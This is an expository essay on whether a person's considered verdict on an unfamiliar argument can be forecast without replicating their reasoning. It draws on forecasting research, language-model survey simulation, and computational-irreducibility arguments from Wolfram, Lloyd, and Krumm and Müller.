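# Whether predicting a person's considered verdict on an argument requires replicating their reasoning

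## What a considered verdict is and what replicating someone's reasoning would mean

A considered verdict is the judgment a person gives on an argument after a stated period of reflection under stated conditions, as opposed to a first reaction, which they give within seconds of meeting the argument. Lawyers try to forecast considered verdicts when they pick a jury, as do authors when they wonder how a referee will judge a paper. The philosophy of mind, the theory of computation and research on forecasting all bear on whether anyone can forecast these verdicts well without going through the person's own thinking.

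The target is the person whose verdict is being predicted, and the predictor is whoever or whatever makes the prediction. Replication means reaching the prediction by going through the steps of the target's reasoning, or steps that map onto them one to one. A shortcut is any method that predicts the verdict without replication.

Suppose Maya, an American voter, comes across an argument for compulsory voting that is new to her. The usual arguments appeal to a duty to vote or to the legitimacy that high turnout confers. *Moving toward the Median* (Oprea, Martin and Brennan 2024) argues instead that compulsory voting would reduce political polarization, because parties move toward the middle when everybody has to vote. Maya has a week to think, and then she accepts or rejects the argument. Here, accepting it means believing, at the end of the week, that it gives good enough reason to make voting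 compulsory. She could agree that polarization would fall and still reject the argument because she objects to forcing anyone to vote.

### The verdict depends on the protocol

"A week's thought" is still too vague a condition for predicting Maya's verdict. Someone has to specify how long she gets, what she may read, whom she may talk to, and whether she hears a forecast of her verdict before giving it, since hearing it could change her mind. The predictor faces a different question if any of these conditions changes.

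In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the AI researcher Owain Evans writes h(x; t) for a person's judgment of claim x after time t. In his made-up example, Alice gives a politician's boast a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after 320 seconds and 0% after five days of research. Real people also changed their judgments in his pilot data. Online workers judged political statements under limits of 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds, and their answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases with the first extension, 11% with the second and 5% with the third. For numerical estimation puzzles, the figures were 13%, 13% and 6%.

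Moral judgments look steadier on average. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* compared people under time pressure with people who had to wait, and found a small, statistically insignificant difference in their moral judgments. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a second chance to think raised the share of utilitarian choices from 0.48 to 0.54 on one class of dilemmas and had no reliable effect on another. A 2012 experiment had suggested that two minutes of reflection make people more sensitive to an argument's strength, but *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reran it on 347 and then 717 Czech students and did not find the effect. I would not infer much about Maya from these results, because they compare seconds of thought with minutes, and a group average can stay the same while individuals change their judgments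 in opposite directions.

Some philosophers require more of a considered judgment than time spent deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that, for John Rawls, judgments count as considered when people make them in circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation. This standard doesn't specify how long the deliberation should last.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines this more exactly in *implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines spending a few days on a question with all the normal tools, including a friend to consult, plus an oracle J that instantly returns his considered judgment on any other question. R[J] denotes the answers he would give with J. If J = R[J], further reflection leaves his judgments unchanged, and J reflects his considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such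 J exists, provided J may answer at random.

Christiano himself points out that these answers can exist without being any good. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's knee-jerk reaction. There could also be an answer V that leads anyone who consults it to answer V to every question, and V would satisfy the equation. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* argues more generally that errors in the setup are likely to produce false convergence, because the only test for when to stop reflecting is internal to the reflection.

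Maya's verdict after a week may not be final, since she might change her mind in a second week. Predicting her verdict next Monday is therefore a different task from predicting the verdict she would hold once nothing more could change her mind. Only the first prediction can be checked on a set date, so this report defines a considered verdict as one reached after a specified period and under specified conditions.

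### What makes the argument new

An argument is new to Maya if she has not come across its central step before, and so has no earlier verdict to recall. Other people may already know the argument. The polarization argument, for example, has been in print since 2024, and her predictor may know it well.

This matters because a predictor who has the argument's text can compare each premise with what Maya believes, look for the step she is most likely to object to, or try the argument on people who resemble her. A predictor who must say how Maya will judge the next argument she meets, without seeing it, has to invent the argument first or average over all the arguments she might meet. That is much harder, but its difficulty isn't evidence that predicting her verdict on a known argument is hard.

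Even so, over a week Maya may think of an objection that nobody has written down, and her verdict may depend on it. Novelty can also directly reduce a predictor's accuracy. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work by Kim and Lee, who trained a language model on a long-running American survey. The model filled in individuals' missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

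### Five ways to predict Maya

The predictor can use Maya's record and data about people like her. Pew Research Center found support for mandatory voting at 36% among Hispanic Americans, 32% among black Americans and 14% among white Americans, so even one demographic fact shifts the odds. Her past votes and her opinions on other policies would shift them further. This method is a shortcut because it doesn't replicate her reasoning about the argument.

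Another shortcut is to judge the argument on its merits and forecast that Maya will get it right. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested an extreme version of this on factual questions. Its "Clairvoyant" predictor had the true answers and assumed that each person would give them with full confidence. It did worse than a predictor that said 50% every time, because people are often unsure of things that are settled. It did better than the 50% predictor once the researchers lowered its confidence to the level people typically show. Compulsory voting has no established right answer, so the predictor would have to rely on its own sense of what makes a good argument, and it would go wrong wherever Maya's sense differs.

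A friend might come closer to Maya's own thinking by setting aside personal opinions and working through the argument from Maya's beliefs. The philosopher Jane Heal calls predicting someone's thoughts by thinking about the same subject matter "co-cognition". It counts as replication if the friend's steps match Maya's. If the friend reaches "reject" by considering individual liberty while Maya gets there by doubting the turnout figures, the forecast is right but the steps differ, so the friend has used a shortcut under the definition above. I expect most real cases to fall somewhere between the two.

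A step-by-step functional simulation of Maya's reasoning replicates it by definition. The simulation has a state for every state of her reasoning and moves from each to the next as she does, whatever it is made of.

"Simulation" often means much less than replicating someone's reasoning. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. They describe at least two ways the model arrives at an answer. It can find the answer in the transcript, or it can infer the answer from general knowledge, such as that a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a job and so unlikely to report having a supervisor at work. Neither process reproduces what the participant thinks when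 reading the question.

Finally, the predictor could build a physical copy of Maya, body and brain, and put the copy through the same week. This is the most complete replication, and the predictor does not need to understand anything that happens inside the copy.

### Scoring a forecast

A good predictor will usually give a probability that Maya accepts the argument, and such forecasts are usually scored by squared error. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if Maya accepts and 0.49 if she rejects. This measure is called the Brier score. Its main attraction, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, is that a predictor can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability it really believes. Perfect foresight scores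 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 if the outcomes are yes or no. In the study by Evans and colleagues, participants instead gave probabilities, many of them near the middle, and always saying 50% scored about 0.14.

A predictor can beat 0.25 while knowing nothing about Maya. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that around 20–30% of Americans support compulsory voting in polls. Suppose that 25% of people like Maya would accept the argument after a week. A predictor who says "reject" for everybody is right 75% of the time. One who gives everybody a 25% chance of accepting scores 0.1875, because always forecasting the base rate p gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Weather forecasters therefore measure skill against the base rate. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines skill as one minus the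 ratio of the forecaster's squared error to p(1 − p). A squared error of 0.15 on Maya and her peers would be a skill of 0.2.

The base rate depends on how the question is worded. When Pew Research Center asked in late 2020 whether it is important for the national government to require all citizens to vote, Americans were split. Support for the policy is also only a proxy for accepting this particular argument after a week's thought, which no poll has measured as far as I know.

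The results of Park and colleagues put the benchmarks side by side. These are the shares of answers to 150 survey questions that each method got right:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Language model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Language model given the person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
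| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Against random guessing the demographic model looks impressive. Against the most common answer it has learned almost nothing about individuals.

### The ceiling set by Maya's own inconsistency

The last row of the table shows a limit on every method. If we reran Maya's week many times from the same start, letting small things vary, such as how she sleeps or which objection comes to mind first, 85% of the reruns might end in acceptance. In that case, no predictor could be right every time. The best it could do is say "accept" and be right 85% of the time, or give the exact odds and score 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

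Replication does not get around this, and done naively it does worse. Run one physical copy of Maya through one week and report its verdict as certain. Copy and original agree only when both accept or both reject, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The squared error is 0.255, slightly worse than saying 50%. Averaging ten copies brings it down to about 0.14. A predictor who learned the odds in some cheaper way would beat both. (A copy that also duplicated every accident of the week would escape the limit, but then it has to replicate Maya's surroundings as well as her reasoning.)

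Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two rounds, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Reasons explain few of these changes. People who changed once were more likely to change again in a third round, and those who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for under a fifth of the changes.

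If we treat each pair of answers as two independent draws from a person's own odds, and leave out neutral answers, a 14% reversal rate puts the maximum accuracy of predictions between 86% and about 92%. The maximum is 86% if all the inconsistency comes from cases where the person is equally likely to give either answer, and about 92% if everyone is equally inconsistent. So the 85% in the example is not far-fetched. But these were quick online judgments, and a week's thought might make people's answers more or less consistent.

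A predictor can correlate with a person's answers more strongly than those answers correlate with the person's earlier ones, because both sets of answers contain noise and an ideal forecast contains none. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) sets out the result from classical test theory that the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. The retest correlation of 0.66 in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data would therefore allow a predictor to reach about 0.81. Retests also count real changes of opinion as inconsistency, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats retest figures as a lower bound.

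### Three claims about replication

Someone might say that we can only know what Maya will conclude by thinking it through as she would. They could mean that replicating her reasoning is necessary to predict her verdict with certainty, with good accuracy, or better than chance. People often fail to distinguish these claims, and an argument for one can give no support to the others.

Arguments from computational irreducibility most naturally support the claim about certainty. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. The claim could be true but matter little in practice, because Maya's inconsistency may prevent even someone who replicates her reasoning from predicting her verdict with certainty.

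The claim about chance is very hard to defend. If chance means a coin toss, the predictor who predicts "reject" for everybody already refutes it. If it means the base rate, the survey results above count against it. However, the survey participants answered on the spot, while Maya has a week to consider an unfamiliar argument.

That leaves good accuracy, which needs a number to mean anything. One reasonable measure is how far a prediction method gets from the base rate toward the ceiling. If everybody were as inconsistent as Maya, the base rate would be 75% correct and the ceiling 85%, or 0.1875 and 0.1275 in squared error. A proof that no shortcut can predict verdicts with certainty wouldn't show how far into that range a shortcut can get.

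## The argument from computation that there is no shortcut to a verdict

The most ambitious case against shortcuts comes from the theory of computation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued for a version of it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), as did Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, though both were writing about human decisions in general. Applied to Maya and compulsory voting, it has three premises and a conclusion:

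1. Maya's reflection is a computation.
2. Computations of this kind are irreducible.
3. Nobody can find the outcome of an irreducible computation without running its steps.
4. So a predictor who wants to know Maya's verdict must do Maya's thinking.

This argument would rule out every shortcut to predicting her verdict with certainty or near certainty, including those nobody has invented yet. It can't rule out every weaker prediction too, because always guessing "reject" already beats a coin toss.

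### Reflection as a computation

Lloyd bases the first premise on the assumptions that the laws of physics govern how people reach decisions and that a Turing machine can simulate those laws. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed list of rules. Lloyd lets the machine draw random numbers, so the premise doesn't require the brain to be deterministic. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, mention another possible basis, the theory that thinking is a kind of computing, but they don't defend either basis.

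The choice determines which steps the predictor has to run. A physical simulation of Maya's brain would run through changes in molecules or cells. Replication requires only the steps of her reasoning, such as wondering whether parties really would move to the middle, or remembering an uncle who refuses to vote on principle. A predictor who followed only those thoughts and ignored the molecules would already be taking an enormous shortcut. Lloyd accepts this when he remarks that simulating a decision process typically takes less effort than simulating the whole organism. A further argument is needed to show that there is no second shortcut from her thoughts to her verdict.

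*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem. If so, a process could be irreducible when described as a sequence of molecular changes but reducible when described as a sequence of thoughts. The premise of irreducibility is plausible enough to accept, as long as the argument uses the same level of description throughout.

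### Cellular automata and the claim about human will

Wolfram's evidence for the second premise comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour by fixed rules. In the simplest kind, each row of black and white cells determines the row below. A cell's colour depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, two of them develop like this from a single black cell:

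| Row | Rule 158 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 11 |
| 2 | 11101 | 111 |
| 3 | 1110011 | 1101 |
| 4 | 111011101 | 11111 |
| 5 | 11100110011 | 110001 |
| 6 | 1110111011101 | 1110011 |

Rule 158 is predictable because its rows have a fixed structure, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Every even row repeats the block 1110 and ends with a 1, so row 1,000 is 1110 written 500 times, followed by a 1. Running the rule down to that row takes about a million cell updates, while writing the row directly takes 2,001 symbols.

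Under Rule 110, a cell turns white if the three cells above it are all black, all white, or black only on the left. Otherwise it turns black. The rule is no more complicated than Rule 158, but Zwirn and Delahaye saw no comparable recipe for its rows. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

Wolfram believes that the only way to find row n of such an automaton is to run the rule n times. As Tabatabaei Ghomi reconstructs his reasoning in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), Wolfram also conjectures that every process, natural or artificial, is universal unless it settles into a constant or repeating pattern. Of the components of our brains, he writes, "I strongly suspect that their overall behavior corresponds to an irreducible computation." He thinks this irreducibility is why the human will appears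 free.

Wolfram's claim of computational irreducibility still lacks a proof. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither makes clear what he means by "as many steps of computation" nor formally proves that fewer won't do. Zwirn and Delahaye ended their paper with a list of candidates still to be proved irreducible, including Rule 110, the factorials and the nth prime number. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still listed Rule 110 as unproven, along with Langton's ant, an automaton in which a single moving "ant" recolours the squares of a grid as it crosses them. The standard example of irreducibility is therefore itself a conjecture, and the second premise extends it by analogy to a person thinking about politics.

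Aиdisorderly pattern is also weak evidence that a computation has no shortcut. Wolfram sorts the 256 rules into four classes by how their patterns look, and claims that no shortcuts exist for the class that looks random or the class that mixes randomness with repetition. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives Rule 90 as an example of the random-looking class. Yet Zwirn and Delahaye show that when Rule 90 starts from one black cell, one can write down any row without computing the earlier ones.

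Universality gives the premise limited support. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a modest factor, on the order of log²(n). Maya is universal in a loose sense, since with enough paper and time she could follow any program's instructions by hand. So no machine could carry out all the computations she could in far fewer steps. But this limit applies to all those programs taken together. Some of them, such as Rule 158, have shortcuts, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a week's reflection on compulsory voting lacks one.

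### What irreducibility means exactly

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to give Wolfram's idea the formal definition it lacked. They first considered calling a process irreducible if nobody can reach its nth state without passing through exactly the same earlier states. This is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. It would never pass through the true earlier states, but nobody would call it a shortcut.

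They also rejected a definition based on speed alone. Even if no program is faster than the process itself, another program might be equally slow and get there by a completely different path. Their own definition therefore requires every program to follow approximately the same path. In words, a function f is irreducible if nobody can compute f(n) for every n without computing something close to f(1), f(2), …, f(n − 1) along the way. In symbols:

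- Let M\* be the most efficient machine that works out f(1), f(2), …, f(n) in order, and let T\*(n) be the number of steps it takes.
- A machine M approximates this enumeration if, on the way to its result for n, it writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁, and one fixed machine P can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in F(i) steps, where F(n) = o(T\*(n)/n).
- f is irreducible if and only if every machine that computes f(n) for all n approximates the enumeration.

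The condition on F means that it grows more slowly than T\*(n)/n, which is the average cost of one state. This keeps P from doing the real work. (*Explaining Emergence* gives a looser version, in which F may grow as fast as T\*(n)/n.)

From this definition Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine M that computes every f(n) can be faster than M\* by more than a constant factor. In their proof, M pauses whenever it writes down an rᵢ, and P turns rᵢ into f(i). The n conversions each take o(T\*(n)/n) time, so together they add o(T\*(n)), which is negligible compared with T\*(n) for large n. The combined machine computes f(1), …, f(n) in order, so it can't be faster than M\* by more than a constant factor. Since the conversions add almost no time, neither can M.

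This secures the third premise but makes the second harder to establish. If "irreducible" only means that no method is faster, a different but equally slow method might exist, and the predictor wouldn't have to replicate anything. If it means that every method follows nearly the same path, the third premise holds by definition, but someone then has to show that Maya's reflection has this much stronger property. Nobody has yet shown it for Rule 110.

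The definition also applies only to endless series of outputs. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any single answer is one that prints it. If Maya is going to reject the argument, the fastest program for her verdict is "print reject". Nobody can be sure beforehand that this is the right program, but because it exists, irreducibility can only be a property of a general rule that covers many cases, not of one verdict on one argument.

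In Maya's case, f(n) could be her leaning after n minutes, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If that function were irreducible, a program that gave her leaning for every n would have to compute something like all her earlier leanings along the way. These are a string of ones and zeros, and need not include any of her thoughts. Alternatively, f(n) could encode her entire state of mind after n minutes. If that function were irreducible, the program would have to reproduce her thoughts, but only because its task is to output all of them, while a predictor only has to output one bit, her verdict.

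One bit of a computation's output can be easy to predict even if the whole output is hard to predict. When Rule 110 starts from a single black cell, the cell directly below it is black in every row, because cells to the right of the start never turn black and a black cell stays black if its right neighbour is white. Anyone can therefore state that cell's colour in row one million without running the rule, whether or not the full rows are irreducible. Similarly, Krumm and Müller note that Kepler's laws let us predict a gas planet's orbit to a good approximation without tracking its molecules. A defender of the argument would have to show that no such shortcut predicts Maya's verdict.

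### Lloyd's diagonal argument

Lloyd offers something Wolfram doesn't, a sketch of an actual proof. He considers "deciders", which are programs that answer yes-or-no questions. If there is no time limit, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can work out, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will answer and what the answer will be. People usually have deadlines, though, so Lloyd also gives a version for deciders that must finish within T steps. It adapts a 1965 method by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns and runs as follows:

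1. Number all the deciders, and number all the questions. Allow each decider T steps per question, where T can grow with the length of the program and the question. Count silence as "no".
2. Suppose there is a general predictor f that always finishes within T steps and is never wrong. Given decider d and question k, it outputs f(d, k), the answer that d will give to k.
3. Build a new decider g. Given question k, it uses f to find out how decider k answers question k, and then gives the opposite answer. So g(k) = NOT f(k, k).
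4. Since f finishes within T steps and reversing an answer is trivial, g finishes within T steps too. It is therefore one of the deciders on the list and has a number.
5. Give g the question with its own number. Since f is never wrong, g's answer must be f(g, g). But by construction it is NOT f(g, g), which is a contradiction.
6. So no such f exists. Any general method for predicting all the deciders must sometimes take longer than T.

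The name "diagonal" comes from the table that this argument uses. Here is the beginning of one, with made-up answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| g | no | yes | no |

The new decider g reverses the bold answers, so it differs from every decider on the list in at least one place. If f were fast enough, g would be on the list too and would therefore differ from itself, which is impossible.

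General prediction is still possible, because a slower predictor can run each decider for T steps and report the answer. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that g needs at most on the order of T² steps.

More importantly, the word "sometimes" in the last step leaves room for many successful predictions. Lloyd, paraphrasing Abraham Lincoln, says that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all decisions all the time. His example of a decider that is easy to predict is a thermostat, which turns on the furnace whenever the room is too cold. Even when a decider is hard to predict, improving the methods can lower the failure rate.

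A predictor that only has to predict Maya's verdict doesn't need a general method, because it can fail on every other decider. The proof gives no reason to think that Maya is one of the hard cases. The hard case it constructs is an unusual program, g, which runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. A person who hears a forecast and defies it somewhat resembles g, but in the basic version of the problem Maya never hears the forecast.

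Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much computational effort as we do "on average". But the diagonal argument proves only that a general method must sometimes take longer. A method that saves no effort in one case out of a million could still save a great deal on average.

His own lunches show that a decision can feel open to the person making it and still be easy for someone else to predict. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew what he would order. But this was a familiar choice, so she could rely on memory in a way that Maya's predictor can't with a new argument.

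### All cases, unlimited time, perfect precision

Even if someone proved Maya's reflection irreducible, it might still be possible to predict her verdict without replicating her reasoning. Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, considers several meanings of irreducibility and finds that each one rules out only prediction for all cases, in unlimited time or at perfect precision.

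If irreducibility is a consequence of the halting problem, it rules out a single algorithm that predicts every computation on every input, but still allows a collection of algorithms that each handle a broad class of cases. He says scientists can accept the halting problem and continue making predictions.

If irreducibility is about how the number of steps grows, as with Zwirn and Delahaye, the guarantee only takes hold as n goes to infinity. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a bacterium that divides once per generation, as do all its descendants, and none dies. Here are three ways to calculate how many there are after n generations:

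- Algorithm A adds one for every bacterium present in each generation, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 additions in total.
- Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, so its number of steps grows in proportion to n.
- Algorithm C calculates 2ⁿ directly, in a number of steps that grows like log n, without visiting the generations in between.

For 20 generations, A needs 1,048,575 additions and B needs 20 doublings. But an algorithm with a worse growth rate can still be faster over a short run. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows this by adding pointless work to B, which doesn't change its growth rate. A is then faster than the padded B for up to about ten generations. Maya's week has a fixed length, so a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit needn't constrain a forecast of where she will be on Monday.

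Another interpretation is that prediction is like a problem for which nobody knows an efficient exact method, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. According to a calculation that Tabatabaei Ghomi cites, a computer that used every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the exact solution for 100 towns. But fast methods can find good approximate solutions, and researchers have even used an amoeba to find them. Other researchers have shown that grouping the cells of an automaton that seems irreducible into larger blocks can make it predictable, though in less detail.

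Irreducibility guarantees that prediction will fail only if prediction must be perfect. By that standard, every natural phenomenon is unpredictable, including the orbits that astronomers forecast with great success. Maya's predictor does not have to be perfect, because the task is to give odds on one yes-or-no verdict at a set date. Maya's own inconsistency would rule out perfect prediction anyway.

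### The cook and the sealed computer

Krumm and Müller make a different claim that doesn't depend on speed. They agree with the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection that irreducibility may explain why people seem free, but not whether they are. They ask whether a decision has its source in the person, and introduce the question with a thought experiment.

John is an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan his whole apartment, including his brain and body, in perfect detail. They load the scan into a powerful computer locked in a safe, and the computer simulates the night and the next morning. Physics is deterministic in this story, so the computer correctly predicts what John makes for breakfast. It may finish before John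 gets up or long afterwards.

The scientists might now tell John that his memories that morning made no difference, because the previous evening's data already fixed what he would cook. According to Krumm and Müller, whether the scientists are justified depends on whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife, not on when the computer finished. If every successful simulation must contain this, John can reasonably count as the source of his decision, provided we identify him with those thoughts and not with the matter in his apartment. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. It means that, typically, any computation that produces the outputs of a process, however slowly, must contain a near-exact image of that process.

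They state their conjecture in terms of universal Turing machines. A universal machine U takes a description p_T of any machine T and an input x, and produces the output T would give, so that U(p_T, x) = T(x). They conjecture that there is a large class of machines T for which every universal machine, on most inputs, has to pass through exact copies of T's successive states, in some suitable form. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller 2021), an earlier version of the paper, made this claim for "most" machines, but the 2023 version no longer does.

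Textbook universal machines work like this. One by the computer scientist Frederick Hennie stores T's rules, current state and tape contents, and updates the state and tape contents one step of T at a time. Anyone who knows the format can read off what T would be doing.

But the conjecture fails for some machines. One such machine computes an enormous prime number and then stops without any output. A universal machine can include a check for that program and stop at once. There are infinitely many such programs, because adding unused states to one produces another. Krumm and Müller therefore limit the conjecture to a large class of machines, which they haven't managed to define.

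They also had trouble defining what it means for one computation to contain an image of another. Their first idea was that some simple function should be able to read T's states off U's. By that definition, a machine that only counts its own steps simulates every machine, because a function can take the count t, run T for t steps itself and report the result. Allowing only very fast functions doesn't solve the problem, because this function runs in time proportional to the length of the counting machine's tape.

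The test can also miss a simulation that exists. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that simulates T step by step but keeps nearly all of T's tape encrypted, decrypting only the cells it is working on. The machine contains an image of T, but no simple function can recover it. They now propose that similar states of T should correspond to similar states of U. They have no rigorous definition of "similar", so this is a direction for research, and they write that they were "not able to settle" the conjecture.

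A lookup table could list every argument of up to 1,000 words with the verdict Maya would give on each. A machine that consulted the table would reproduce her verdicts without representing her thinking. Matching Maya's verdicts on a finite set of arguments therefore doesn't require thinking like her at the moment of prediction. The table isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, which is about universal machines with unlimited possible inputs and allows for exceptions.

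But someone has to fill in the table first, either by running copies of Maya, in which case the replication happened earlier, or by some other method, in which case they already had a shortcut. A table therefore doesn't help with an argument that is new to the person who compiled it.

The other case is a calculator, which can perfectly predict a schoolchild's correct answers without following the child's steps. To multiply 17 by 24, the child might add 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. A calculator that works in binary can instead split 24 into 16 and 8, and add 17 × 16 = 272 and 17 × 8 = 136. The two methods agree on every multiplication, but nothing in the calculator corresponds to the 340 or the 68.

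One can build a universal machine that recognizes the program for the schoolchild's method and runs the binary method in its place. Krumm and Müller use the same device against their prime-number machine. Since the conjecture is about every universal machine, one such machine is enough to exclude schoolbook multiplication from the class. Any other process is also excluded if a sufficiently different process has the same outputs. To place Maya's reasoning in the class, we would therefore already have to know that no such process gives her verdicts, which the argument was supposed to establish. Even a proof of the conjecture would leave open whether her reasoning belongs to the class.

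### Steps and seconds

Even if the argument from irreducibility succeeds, the predictor could still know Maya's verdict before she does. Irreducibility limits how far the number of steps can be reduced, but how long each step takes depends on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a modern computer gets the result of a program sooner than an old one does. Steps and duration are easily confused because computer scientists, including Lloyd in his proof, use "time" to mean the number of steps.

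Suppose a machine can run through the steps of Maya's reasoning a thousand times as fast as she can. It would finish her week of reasoning in about ten minutes. The machine takes no shortcut, but the predictor still knows the verdict almost a week early. Lloyd describes a simulated brain that reaches a decision before the real one, and says it would be demoralizing to have a computer present you with your own hard-won conclusion. He adds that the most powerful supercomputers at the time of his writing could not simulate a human being in this way.

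The number of steps also depends on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye calculate that a Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n³ steps to produce n rows of an automaton such as Rule 110, while a machine with two tapes needs only n². Hardware that updates all the cells of a row at once needs only n clock ticks. By a general theorem, one can also replace a machine that takes f(n) steps with another that takes εf(n) + n, for any ε > 0, however small. Someone who claims that a predictor needs "as many steps" as Maya therefore has to specify the machine and say whether a constant factor counts.

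A shortcut around a person's reasoning can take longer than the reasoning itself. A researcher might spend a month surveying people like Maya and arrive at a forecast three weeks after she has given her verdict, without having replicated any of her thinking. The argument from computation is only about whether a predictor can avoid replicating her reasoning, which is a separate question from whether the predictor can know her verdict early.

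Other people can simulate Maya's reasoning on a faster machine, but she has no faster brain on which to run it herself. If she tried to predict her verdict by simulating every step, she would finish no earlier than by just thinking. Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

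## Forecasting a verdict without forecasting the thoughts that lead to it

A person's verdict on an argument can be easy to predict even when the thoughts leading to it are not. Suppose Maya spends a week considering an argument about voting. She may start with the turnout figures or with her uncle who refuses to vote, read an article, argue with a colleague and change her mind twice. Whichever path her thoughts take, she will end up either accepting or rejecting the argument. If most of the possible paths end in rejection, a predictor can forecast that she will reject it without knowing which path she will take.

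A question with only two possible answers can still be impossible to forecast reliably without working out the answer. For example, someone who can't calculate a very late digit of π can only guess whether it is even.

### Predicting an automaton at lower resolution

When Rule 110 starts from one black cell, the cells directly below it are predictable even if the full rows are not. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, took all 256 of Wolfram's rules and looked for a coarser description of each one that follows a simple rule of its own. They call this coarse-graining, and it works as follows:

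1. Choose a block size N and treat every N neighbouring cells as a single block.
2. Run the automaton for N steps on every possible row of three adjacent blocks, and record the pattern that the middle block ends up with.
3. Give each pattern a colour, using fewer colours than there are patterns. This step throws information away.
4. Check whether the colours of three adjacent blocks always determine the middle block's colour N steps later. If they don't, try another colouring or another block size.

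When a colouring passes the check, colouring the starting row and then running the coarse rule gives exactly the same result as running the full automaton and then colouring its last row. The coarse forecast therefore leaves out detail without introducing errors.

Israeli and Goldenfeld managed this for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and with the variants of those rules that swap left and right or black and white. They don't know whether a bigger search would have succeeded.

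One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's successes is Rule 146, whose patterns look random, though nobody has proved it irreducible. They grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black, so every black stretch loses a cell at each end at every step. After 300 steps of Rule 146, a block of three is therefore entirely black if and only if it lies at the centre of 603 cells that were all black at the start, which anyone can check from the first row without running the steps.

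But the forecast gives no information about how black and white cells are arranged in any other block. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the two physicists show that a small change to the starting row of Rule 146 can have effects that spread without limit, while the coarse forecast stays the same. They compare this to a chaotic system that can settle into either of two regions and then keep moving around inside it. One may be able to predict which region the system will end up in, but not its route. Maya's predictor hopes for something similar, with "accept" and "reject" as the two regions.

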